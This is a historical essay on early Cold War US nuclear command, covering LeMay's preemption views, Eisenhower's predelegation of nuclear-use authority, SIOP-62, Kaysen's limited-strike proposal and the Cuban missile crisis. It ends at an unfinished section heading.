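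The weakness in this reasoning is that LeMay could not count on seeing an attack coming. He told the War College that American intelligence was "pretty sorry" at answering the questions he cared about. He expected it to improve, but never enough to tell him which aircraft would leave which field, and when, to attack the United States. He said the decision would come sometime between the first intelligence report that the Soviets intended to attack and the first bomb falling on America, but "what that time will be, I don't know."

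Someone would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether an attack was coming. Bombers gathering at forward airfields might mean an attack, an exercise, or a precaution against an American attack. SAC's own behaviour shows how hard it would be to tell these apart. It staged unannounced mass take-offs on Saturday afternoons, and its best war plan began by moving hundreds of aircraft to Britain, Morocco and Alaska. A Soviet officer who reasoned as LeMay did would have had to treat that movement as the sign of a coming attack.

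LeMay also told the War College that he could not imagine a complete surprise and that the Soviets could not destroy his force on the ground. If he was right, SAC could survive a first strike and retaliate, and the threat of retaliation might be enough to prevent the attack. SAC would then not need preemption to survive, but preemption could still be a way to save American cities if deterrence had already failed. Its value would depend on being nearly certain that deterrence had failed.

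### Schelling's objection

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on the mutual fear of surprise attack, Schelling described a householder and a burglar, each tempted to shoot because the other might. He asked whether a small initial fear might multiply as each side took account of the other's fear.

A simple calculation, which is not Schelling's own, shows how fear of an attack could lead a country to strike first. Suppose the country would lose 100 units if it were struck first, 40 if it struck first, because some of the enemy's bombers would survive, and nothing if peace held. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 times the chance of an enemy attack, so it does better to strike once it puts that chance above 40%.

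Now suppose each side sees a 10% chance that the other will attack out of pure ambition, and then adds some fraction of the fear it believes the other feels. If the fraction is a half, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20%, and both sides wait. If the fraction is four-fifths, the total is 10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on, or 50%. Both sides now have reason to attack, although neither has become more ambitious.

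The fraction is likely to be larger when each side knows that the other's plans depend on going first. Every improvement in SAC's ability to catch Soviet bombers on the ground gave the Soviets another reason to launch early, which undermined LeMay's argument. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can kill people but cannot damage the other side's bombers is safer in one respect than a weapon aimed at airfields, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first.

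He also saw a solution, which was to make the bombers hard to destroy. If dispersal and warning reduce the harm of being struck first from 100 to 50, the country in the example should wait until it is 80% sure of an attack, so a 50% fear of attack no longer leads to war. LeMay's dispersal drills served this purpose, though he may have had others.

In a 1956 statement to a House committee, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, LeMay called Soviet leaders reasonable and practical men who would not start a war while they doubted they could win it. He argued that America had the power to deter them only because it clearly had the strength to win. This argument applies to a Soviet leader who is considering aggression, but not to one who has concluded that war is coming anyway and wants to lose fewer cities.

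### What LeMay was allowed to do

On paper LeMay had no authority to start a war. Commanders did not begin to receive predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons until the later 1950s. "I move when I am told," he said at the War College. At Omaha he told the officers that the Joint Chiefs were his bosses, and that one of them had recently admitted fearing that LeMay would go off and bomb wherever he pleased. He did have discretion over how to fight. Old told the same audience that only LeMay knew exactly how SAC would conduct the war and that he would decide at the time.

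For several years LeMay did not have the bombs. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held them, which is why the bombers in the 1950 plan had to stop at storage sites. President Truman released nine to the air force in April 1951, during the Korean War, but LeMay still told the War College in 1954 that the military had none at its disposal. An exercise in May 1953 showed how much delay this caused. The planners allowed two hours for a simulated presidential approval. The air force issued its orders after 6 hours and 24 minutes, word reached the weapons organisation at Sandia, New Mexico, after 7 hours and 48 minutes, and transport aircraft then took nearly a day to fly the bombs to England. LeMay said he would rather put up with the delay than with newspaper stories about untrustworthy generals.

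LeMay gave a different account in a 1984 group interview, which the Office of Air Force History published as *Strategic Air Warfare* in 1988. He recalled sending someone to talk to the officer who controlled access to the bombs. If he woke up one morning and Washington had gone, he intended to take the bombs, and he said that the two sides had an understanding. He said he never had to do it. This first-hand testimony deserves more weight than gossip, but he gave it more than thirty years after the event. He was also describing what he would do after the government had been destroyed, which is very different from starting a war on his own judgement.

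### "It's my policy"

The evidence that LeMay would have gone further comes mainly from Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped direct the Gaither Committee, a civilian panel that studied American defences for President Eisenhower in 1957. Sprague recorded the story on 5 March 1986 for a public television series, and the transcript is in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986*. Fred Kaplan had already published the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* in 1983, twenty-six years after the conversation it describes.

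Sprague said he visited SAC headquarters in mid-September 1957 and saw a map showing how long each base had taken to get its aircraft into the air in a recent exercise. He worked out that if the first warning came when Soviet bombers crossed the radar line in Canada, not one American bomber would escape. LeMay did not seem concerned. He took Sprague alone into a room where messages were arriving from SAC planes flying around the Soviet Union and sometimes over it. LeMay said he would know from these messages if the Soviets were massing their aircraft, and if he concluded that they were about to attack, he would destroy the aircraft on the ground. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. LeMay replied, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy."

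Sprague was amazed but also relieved, because he feared for the country's safety. He kept the conversation to himself, explaining that a general who disobeys policy is a bum if he loses and a hero if he wins.

Sprague's memory was not perfect. LeMay had handed SAC to General Thomas Power at the start of July 1957 and become the air force's vice chief of staff, so either Sprague had the September date wrong or LeMay was speaking for a force he no longer commanded. Sprague also claimed that within a week of his report to Eisenhower that November, SAC had a third of its planes in the air around the clock, but Deaile gives the normal number of bombers on airborne alert as twelve, as late as October 1962.

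Jerome Wiesner, a scientist on the same committee, recalled a similar exchange with a very different ending, in which LeMay said it was his job to make it possible for the president to change his mind. When the interviewer told Sprague this, he answered that Wiesner had not been in the room. The interviewer then asked whether LeMay had meant that he would act without reference to higher authority. The transcript records no spoken answer before the next question.

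Sprague's account of when LeMay would strike closely matches the 1954 lecture, so that part is believable. The account is much weaker evidence that LeMay would have struck without an order. It also suggests that LeMay had become more confident, because in 1954 he had not expected intelligence ever to give him the kind of certainty he claimed to Sprague.

### Eisenhower and preventive war

Eisenhower considered preventive war before rejecting it. In a memorandum to Dulles in September 1953, he wondered whether the cost of an endless arms race might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that he "wouldn't even listen to anyone seriously" who proposed such a thing. Under the basic national security policy he approved a few months later, the United States and its allies were to "reject the concept of preventive war".

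An officer at Omaha had already asked LeMay how SAC's plans fitted the stated policy of never striking first. LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war, but he thought the United States would not hesitate to strike first if pushed far enough into a corner, and he cited the country's earlier wars as proof.

Preemption was a harder question for Eisenhower. In January 1956 he heard an estimate of the damage a Soviet attack would do if the United States had a month's warning. He wrote in his diary that the only way to reduce the losses would be to attack first during that month, but that this would go against American traditions and looked impossible, since Congress would have to vote for war in secret. Sprague, who had sat through many meetings with Eisenhower, was "absolutely certain" that the president had no secret understanding with LeMay.

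The generals also disagreed among themselves. The U.S. Air Force's notes of the meeting, *Commanders' Conference, 4-7 November 1957* (1957), do not name the speakers. One speaker warned that if the United States attacked Russia that day, millions of Americans would die. He thought it would take more than two years to win support for preemption. Another said the country must be ready to absorb the first blow, and the next speaker objected that nobody could do anything after such a blow.

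### The historians' dispute

Trevor Albertson, a former air force officer who worked largely from LeMay's papers, gives the most sympathetic reading of LeMay in *Winning Armageddon* (2019). He argues that LeMay wanted to avoid war, rejected preventive war, and saw preemption as a defence against an attack already on its way. In his account, LeMay believed the proper target was the enemy's air force, not its cities. Kenneth Katz, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, found the thesis well supported but asked how LeMay could trust intelligence reports enough to act on them. He also asked whether presidents had ever agreed, and whether war plans built on preemption might have committed them to a kind of war they had not chosen.

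Richard Rhodes, in his 1995 *New Yorker* article and in the book *Dark Sun*, portrays LeMay as more dangerous. He stresses LeMay's readiness to act without orders, and reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory that might have provoked a war. Some of the evidence comes from LeMay himself, who said in the 1984 interview that in the 1950s the United States could have beaten the Soviet Union with losses not much above SAC's normal accident rate. The remark shows that he thought a war could be won, but not that he tried to start one.

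The documents of 1954 support Albertson on preventive war, which LeMay disowned in front of officers who would have been glad to find fault with him. He also showed some restraint, telling the same audience that he would not fight in Indochina at all and that the conflict there needed a political settlement. But the documents do not support the idea that he would have spared cities, since the attack he called ideal would have struck airfields and industry in the same two hours.

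One of LeMay's answers at Omaha fits badly with a purely defensive doctrine, because it proposed escalation against a country that was not about to attack. Asked what he would do if fighting resumed in Korea, he said he would drop a few bombs in China, Manchuria and south-eastern Russia. He complained that his own side had only ever called the bet in such "poker games" and ought to try raising it.

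Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) relies less on guesses about what LeMay secretly wanted. It traces how the stockpile, the target lists and SAC's freedom from outside supervision grew together through the 1950s. Each increase in bombs or targets justified an increase in the other. Presidents set the general policy, but SAC wrote the plans, which called for a huge attack delivered as early as possible. A president who shared none of LeMay's views would still have had to go to war with what LeMay had prepared, and would have had less time to think about it than the six days that the 1950 plan allowed.

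## Authority to use nuclear weapons given in advance, 1957–1961

A Soviet attack on Washington might kill the president or cut him off before he could give an order, leaving SAC waiting for one that nobody could send. President Eisenhower responded by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a policy called predelegation. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to guard against the same danger.

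Eisenhower began with air defence, where there was the least time to respond. In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended shooting down bombers with nuclear warheads, because a large explosion made up for poor aim. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority" to fire them, and Eisenhower granted it on 18 April 1956. This was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, the head of air defence, explained it to a magazine in September 1957, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Few people reacted until *The New York Times* repeated the story a year later.

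Killian's panel thought these small warheads, exploding high up, would do little harm to people below. In May 1957, Eisenhower took the far graver step of giving permission to attack targets on land or to retaliate against the Soviet Union.

### The authorisation of 1957

In September 1958, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, described the authorisation's provisions in a memorandum published as *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack by air, as before, and now also by sea. They could also use them to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against Soviet or Chinese attack, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

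The authorisation could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. A February 1957 draft, summarised in Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

The new permissions could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and both the State Department and Eisenhower had approved them. Lay questioned several passages in the August 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat, yet it gave as an example one submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. Commanders could assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft making an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay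 asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also allowed commanders to strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which he thought might amount to retaliation.

### The instructions of 1959

According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), Eisenhower approved a first version of the instructions in January 1959 and kept revising it until May 1960. The Joint Chiefs drew up separate versions for individual commanders around December 1959. The versions for SAC, the Atlantic and Europe are partly public.

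The SAC version, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, allowed a commander to act only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or his successor. His authority lasted only until he could reach one of them, and he had to ensure that he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". He could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity".

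The SAC commander could retaliate only under further conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and the commander had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. He could strike only the enemy identified as responsible. If his forces were flying from an ally's territory, he had to respect any agreement with that ally.

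The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* describes the checks in more detail. The commander had to identify every possible channel of communication beforehand and use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume that one had occurred "only when" he had established that communications were impossible, so a loss of communications could count as evidence of nuclear war. He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, a useful precaution if communications had failed for another reason.

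The instructions were looser about attacks on American forces overseas. As Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, they did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. But according to a 1964 White House summary, he had to try to consult the president, as far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command", and he could not automatically attack Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. An officer whose forces were being destroyed could easily conclude that he had no time to keep trying to reach the president.

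Much of the text remains secret. The published version of SAC's instructions lacks three whole pages, and the Atlantic version lacks six. The clause on SAC's commander breaks off where it would say what he should do once he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. Burr reports that the Defense Department apparently objected to full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect in 2001.

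### Eisenhower's worry about reckless use

Eisenhower edited the drafts himself because he feared that loose wording might start a war. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require greater delegation. He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State Dulles worried that the allies would find out and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces.

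In December 1958 Eisenhower objected to commanders passing their authority down without his approval, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he still worried about "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet them and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the rules. In the end Eisenhower relied on their discipline, although he was planning for a situation in which many of them might have been killed.

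### Ellsberg on Admiral Felt

Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, head of the Pacific Command. He told a San Francisco news conference in 1977 that he had seen an authorisation for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting. He also described a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. According to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), the major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

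Forty years later, in *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), Ellsberg said that Felt had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet, and that commanders there had passed it further down. He added that communications in the Pacific failed for part of every day. If Felt's instructions resembled the Atlantic commander's, an ordinary breakdown could have partly met the test for assuming an attack, though Felt would first have had to try every other channel.

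The declassified papers support part of this account by confirming that Eisenhower delegated authority, a fact officials had hidden for years. The Seventh Fleet was a numbered fleet, so its commander was at the lowest level the 1957 authorisation allowed, although Eisenhower wanted to approve such extensions of authority himself. The released papers name the SAC, Atlantic and European commanders "among others", so Felt may well have been included.

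Ellsberg is the only source for the handwritten letter, Felt's delegation to the fleet, the further delegation below it, and what the major told him. He was in a position to know, and he was right about the main secret two decades before the government released the documents, but that does not corroborate each detail. Even if the major believed he could launch his planes, he did not necessarily have permission. The belief could still have been dangerous, because permissive action links did not yet protect the bombs.

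### The Taiwan Strait, August 1958

The draft that troubled Lay reached Eisenhower with a letter dated 23 August 1958, the day Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy. The Nationalist government on Taiwan held the island, which lies just off the mainland. American plans for a war there relied on nuclear strikes against Chinese airfields, and senior commanders expected to carry them out if the fighting spread. Eisenhower overruled them, ordering American forces to begin with conventional weapons and requiring a further decision from him before any use of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *National Security Policy* lists in its contents a single meeting at which he discussed both the crisis and the draft instructions with Gordon Gray, his national security adviser.

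The two policies were compatible. Eisenhower was alive and reachable, and the crisis lasted for weeks, so the commanders had no reason to act without him. But they had been more willing than he was to use nuclear weapons, and predelegation would have given the decision to officers like them when he could no longer overrule them.

### SIOP-62

Burr notes that exactly how predelegation related to the war plan remains unclear. Still, from April 1961 a SAC commander retaliating on his own authority would very probably have used SIOP-62, the first plan to combine the air force's and navy's targets. A joint staff in Omaha wrote it under guidance that Eisenhower had approved, though the plan's destructiveness dismayed him.

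The most useful description of the plan is attached to a memorandum by Kaysen (1961), *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. The plan's sixteen options shared the same list of targets but differed in how long SAC and the other forces had to prepare, and therefore in how many weapons they could launch.

| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | None | About 28 hours |
| Aircraft and missiles | 874 | 2,258 |
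| Weapons | 1,447 | 3,423 |
| Aiming points | 480 | 1,077 |
| Soviet cities attacked | 199 | 295 |
| Chinese cities attacked | 49 | 78 |
| Soviet population killed | 37% | 54% |
| Chinese population killed | 10% | 16% |

The death estimates counted fallout only for the first 72 hours, so they were probably too low. The figures also don't fully agree. Burr, working from a Joint Chiefs report of June 1961, gives the higher Soviet toll as 108 million people out of 217 million, but 54% of that population would be about 117 million. He also puts the alert force at over 1,700 weapons. Neither difference changes the scale of the attack, which would have struck China even if it had stayed out of the war.

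The numbers were large partly because planners wanted a 95% assurance of destroying targets that directly threatened the United States, but an average weapon had only a 56.8% chance of arriving and exploding. If weapons fail independently, two give an 81.3% chance that at least one works, three give 91.9%, and four give 96.5%. To reach 95%, a planner would therefore send four, even though all four might arrive. Nobody outside the planning staff had the job of asking whether so many were necessary, and the staff assigned every weapon the services had made available.

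Even so, the Joint Chiefs estimated that a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic forces. The rest could still have devastated American and allied cities.

### Kaysen's objection

Carl Kaysen was a Harvard economist working for McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. In the summer of 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to give East Germany control over the routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside its territory. American plans called for ground forces to push through in growing numbers if the routes closed. On 5 September Kaysen wrote to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, asking what would happen if those forces failed.

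If a three-division attack was defeated, the next step was SIOP-62, a nuclear plan that would kill about half the Soviet population. Kaysen asked whether this was an appropriate response and whether the president would be ready to order it. Khrushchev could also ask whether the president would order it, which made the threat hard to believe. The plan was also poorly suited to a first strike, because so many aircraft would warn the Soviets and make retaliation inevitable.

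Kaysen's other objection concerned false alarms. SAC might launch its bombers on a mistaken warning and then recall them under positive control, a precaution meant to give leaders time to reconsider. The first wave would take about six hours to reach the line where it had to turn back, and after returning it would need about eight more before it could take off again. The Soviets might stage a feint to exploit this gap. Worse, American leaders might refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis.

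He proposed preparing a much smaller first strike on Soviet long-range forces. An annex listed 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aiming points at missile sites, 88 in all. The first wave would attack the 62 points at bomber bases and missile sites. If 21 bombers could each hit two nearby points, 41 would be enough, or 55 after allowing for losses on the way. They would cross the border at low altitude, widely spread out, and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes. Other aircraft would attack the staging bases an hour later.

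The annex estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million people, perhaps 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its forces, in line with Brodie's argument, and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

The scheme depended on several guesses. Nobody knew exactly how many missile sites the Soviets had, and some of their bombers or submarines might escape. A few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people. Khrushchev would also have had to recognise the attack as limited while bombs were falling on his country, and still have enough control over his forces to hold them back. A smaller plan might have tempted a president to strike first, whereas SIOP-62 would have deterred him. Kaysen would have replied that the president might have to choose between the small attack and SIOP-62, with no option of staying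 out of war.

The military had reasons for preferring a single plan. In June 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued that the United States could not safely hold weapons in reserve until those weapons were harder to destroy, and that many Soviet military targets were close to civilians. Kaysen's annex also reported a fear that if a surprise attack destroyed the high command, the surviving forces might not know which of several plans to carry out. Like predelegation, a single plan would therefore help those forces respond without the high command.

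### Kennedy's attempts to take control back

Kennedy learned about predelegation on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, when Eisenhower and an aide showed him the emergency papers that would travel with him. Bundy soon warned him that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place because, according to Burr, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings.

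Kennedy instead looked for more choices and firmer physical control of the weapons. By the autumn of 1961 his officials had written a plan for Berlin that began with small probes, moved through economic and naval pressure to conventional fighting, and used nuclear weapons only if these failed. In June 1962 he turned to permissive action links, a type of lock, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where the dangers included theft and use by allied troops. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 paper giving the work the highest national priority and an August 1963 paper on a lock for the Minuteman missile. These dates suggest that few weapons had locks during the Cuban crisis of October 1962.

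The NATO order did not cover Felt's weapons in the Pacific, and the navy's submarine missiles went without such locks throughout the Cold War. A lock could not withdraw permission that a commander already had, or stop him if he or his staff held the codes. It also could not help him judge whether the attack he was answering was real. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, worried in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes them as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

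In October 1968, Johnson's advisers found that the instructions still called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. This applied even after a conventional attack or an accident, and regardless of which country was responsible. The advisers recommended a limited response against the country responsible, and no nuclear response to a conventional attack. Johnson approved new instructions the next day.

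## LeMay against Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis

By October 1962 LeMay was the air force's chief of staff. He no longer commanded bombers, but as one of the Joint Chiefs he could advise the president on how to use them.

The crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in western Cuba on 14 October. President Kennedy saw the photographs two days later. The Soviet Union was secretly installing medium-range missiles that could reach Washington, and building sites for others with a longer range. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery on television and declared a "quarantine", a naval blockade of offensive weapons that would begin on the 24th. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey (Norris, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*,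 2012).

### The meeting of 19 October

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs for forty-five minutes on the fourth morning of the crisis, just before he left on a campaign trip. He switched on his hidden recorder as the meeting began, and Naftali and Zelikow (2001) print the transcript in *The Presidential Recordings*.

Kennedy was already leaning towards a blockade. The Joint Chiefs had met at nine and settled on a surprise air attack on a wide range of Cuban military targets, followed by a complete blockade, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. They would tell the British prime minister two hours before the attack. LeMay said that blockading only offensive weapons, as the State Department proposed, would be "sure disaster". The Chiefs disagreed about invading Cuba, which their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, resisted.

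Kennedy began by saying that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviets would have a clear excuse to take West Berlin, just as they had crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956 while Britain was fighting Egypt. Europeans would blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". His only remaining choice would then be to fire nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". Kaysen had warned of the same problem a year earlier. A blockade might lead the Soviets to blockade Berlin in return, and doing nothing would leave the missiles in place when Khrushchev next pressed him on Berlin. Kennedy thought he had no satisfactory option.

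LeMay thought Kennedy had only one option, "direct military action". He argued that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles were far too large to hide there, though American officials took a few more days to realise it. LeMay also wanted to destroy Cuba's aircraft, radar and communications. His forces could attack at dawn on Sunday the 21st, although he preferred Tuesday.

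LeMay did not believe that Kennedy would lose Berlin by attacking Cuba. He thought the Soviets would push harder in Berlin if the United States did nothing, because "they've got us on the run". Kennedy asked what their reprisal would be. LeMay answered "without missing a beat", according to History News Network's account of the tape. He expected no reprisal, provided that Kennedy told the Soviets that the United States would still fight for Berlin.

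LeMay then said that the blockade would lead "right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison was also a personal insult to Kennedy, whose father had supported appeasement as ambassador in London. After a pause marked in the transcript, LeMay said that Soviet aircraft in Cuba would attack the blockading forces, and that the United States would drift into war while missiles were already "staring us in the face".

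Kennedy was not persuaded. He said the Soviets could not let the Americans destroy their missiles, "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". He pointed out that Moscow had expelled two Americans after the Americans seized two Soviet officials at the United Nations as spies. LeMay cited Lebanon, where the Soviets had backed off after American marines landed in 1958. Neither comparison was much use, since no Soviet soldier had died in either case. Taylor took a position between them, expecting the Soviets to do something to save face but less than Kennedy feared.

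Kennedy also doubted that the missiles changed much. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, observed that the Soviet Union had been aiming a greater force at the United States for months and that nobody had attacked Russia. Kennedy agreed that the missiles added to the danger but did not create it. The Soviets would soon have enough long-range missiles to kill 80 or 100 million Americans whatever happened in Cuba. LeMay replied that missiles in Cuba would be more accurate against some fifty targets and would let Khrushchev blackmail the United States and South America.

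LeMay told Kennedy that allies, neutrals and many Americans would see a blockade as weak, and that the president was "in a pretty bad fix". Kennedy asked him to repeat it, then said, "You're in there with me."

The recorder kept running after Kennedy left. Shoup complained that somebody had to stop the civilians from doing things "piecemeal", and LeMay agreed. He had raised the same objection to fighting slowly in Korea. But he was willing to delay an attack briefly. That afternoon Taylor reported that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, feared that people would compare a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. LeMay said he would accept twenty-four hours so that the government could inform its allies.

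Naftali and Zelikow believe that Kennedy came out of the meeting less sure of the blockade than before. Bundy, his national security adviser, had changed his mind overnight and now favoured an air strike, and Kennedy asked him to keep that option open. *Time* magazine, however, has treated the recording of the meeting as the key to how Kennedy chose the blockade.

### What neither man knew

American intelligence put the Soviet garrison at about a quarter of its real size, which Norris gives as 41,902 on 24 October. Many of the nuclear warheads had already arrived, including some that no American at the meeting suspected.

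| Weapon | Use | Warheads in Cuba on 19 October | Warheads that arrived on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-4 missile | American cities up to 1,300 miles away | 36 | 0 |
| SS-5 missile | American cities at longer range | 0 | 24, never unloaded |
| FKR cruise missile | Targets up to 111 miles away | 36 | 44 |
| Luna rocket | Troops on the battlefield | 12 | 0 |
| IL-28 bomber | Tactical bombing | 6 | 0 |
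| Total | | 90 | 68 |

Of these 158 warheads, the 98 for cruise missiles, Luna rockets and bombers were tactical weapons. Another four were on submarines at sea. The Americans photographed Luna launchers on 25 October and knew the launchers could fire nuclear rockets, but discounted the possibility that the warheads were in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive (2013). They also mistook the FKR cruise missiles for conventional coastal defence weapons. At the meeting Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, may have been unknowingly describing nuclear weapons when he mentioned three groups of cruise missiles "primarily for coast defense" as a threat to the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

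McNamara did not learn about the tactical warheads until a conference in Havana in 1992.

It is unclear even from Soviet testimony how many of the SS-4s were ready to fire. Their commander, General Igor Statsenko, wrote in December 1962 that he could have launched from all twenty-four of his launchers on 27 October. Norris, citing Statsenko, gives a much lower figure of six to eight operational missiles on 28 October.

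### What an attack could have met

Any account of what would have followed an attack is speculative, but the American plan gives some dates. If LeMay's aircraft had struck on Tuesday 23 October, an invasion could have begun a week later and continued for eleven days. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), the Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

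LeMay told Kennedy he could "guarantee hitting" the missiles, but he could promise this only for those the Americans had found. A participant in the crisis recalled in Time that a strike might have left "one or two or five" missiles, and that when he heard this, he knew Kennedy would choose the quarantine.

Much depends on what General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, would have done with his tactical nuclear weapons. In September, Moscow drafted an order that would have let him use them against an American invasion if he could not reach his superiors, much as Eisenhower had authorised American commanders. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that commanders had received the same permission orally. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet nuclear command, maintains instead that Pliyev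 never had this authority during the crisis and that the warheads were stored away from the missiles.

On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using nuclear weapons, and on the 27th he explicitly forbade their use without an order from Moscow. No lock or code would have prevented Soviet officers from firing them without that order. The National Security Archive interprets the second message as a sign that Soviet leaders feared their officers might do so.

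The first of these orders came on the day of Kennedy's speech. LeMay wanted to attack without a speech, so his bombs might have fallen before Moscow tightened its control. They might also have cut Pliyev's communications, which was the situation the unsigned order described.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* argues that an air strike would probably have led to a nuclear attack on Guantánamo, and that tactical nuclear weapons would almost certainly have wiped out an invasion force. This is too confident, since it assumes that Soviet officers would have disobeyed their last written orders. But LeMay's forecast that the Soviets would not retaliate was riskier, because acting on it would have left a decision about nuclear war to officers who were under bombardment and had weapons he did not know about.

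Even without Pliyev, the fighting might have spread. In a story Norris repeats, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured an air strike, predicted that the Soviets would respond by destroying the American missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, he said, "That's when we hope that cooler heads will prevail".

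### SAC at DEFCON 2

On 21 October, the Joint Chiefs ordered American forces worldwide to go to DEFCON 3 from the moment of Kennedy's speech (State Department Office of the Historian, *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands*). SAC then went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts the move to DEFCON 2 within hours of the speech, while other accounts give 24 October.

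By that day SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready. Sixty-five armed bombers were in the air at any moment, up from the usual twelve. The generals also wanted nuclear bombs loaded on F-100 fighter-bombers in Europe. Kennedy had forbidden this in April because the bombs had no electronic locks, but on 27 October he gave way.

General Thomas Power, LeMay's former deputy and his successor at SAC, had orders to go on full alert. On 24 October he also spoke to all his bomber wings by radio, in uncoded English so that the Soviets could listen. He told his crews that the country faced a serious situation and that SAC was in "an advanced state of readiness".

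Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who took part in the crisis, later wrote that Power, without permission, had chosen to send his orders uncoded to "rub it in". According to Garthoff, neither Kennedy nor McNamara nor Taylor knew. Garthoff's source was George Keegan, SAC's intelligence chief, who had been present and told him soon afterwards.

The text of the message, which Scott Sagan found, makes Power's motive less clear. Power mostly urged caution. He asked for "calm judgement" and told anyone unsure of what to do to telephone headquarters "if time permits". A commander trying to prevent an accident could have said the same things, although he could have said them in code. Power's reputation adds to the suspicion. Sagan quotes one of Power's subordinate commanders, who used to worry that Power "was not stable".

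Kennedy was trying to control how much pressure he put on Khrushchev. Whatever General Power intended, he may have been adding to that pressure without telling Kennedy.

### Did nuclear superiority decide the outcome?

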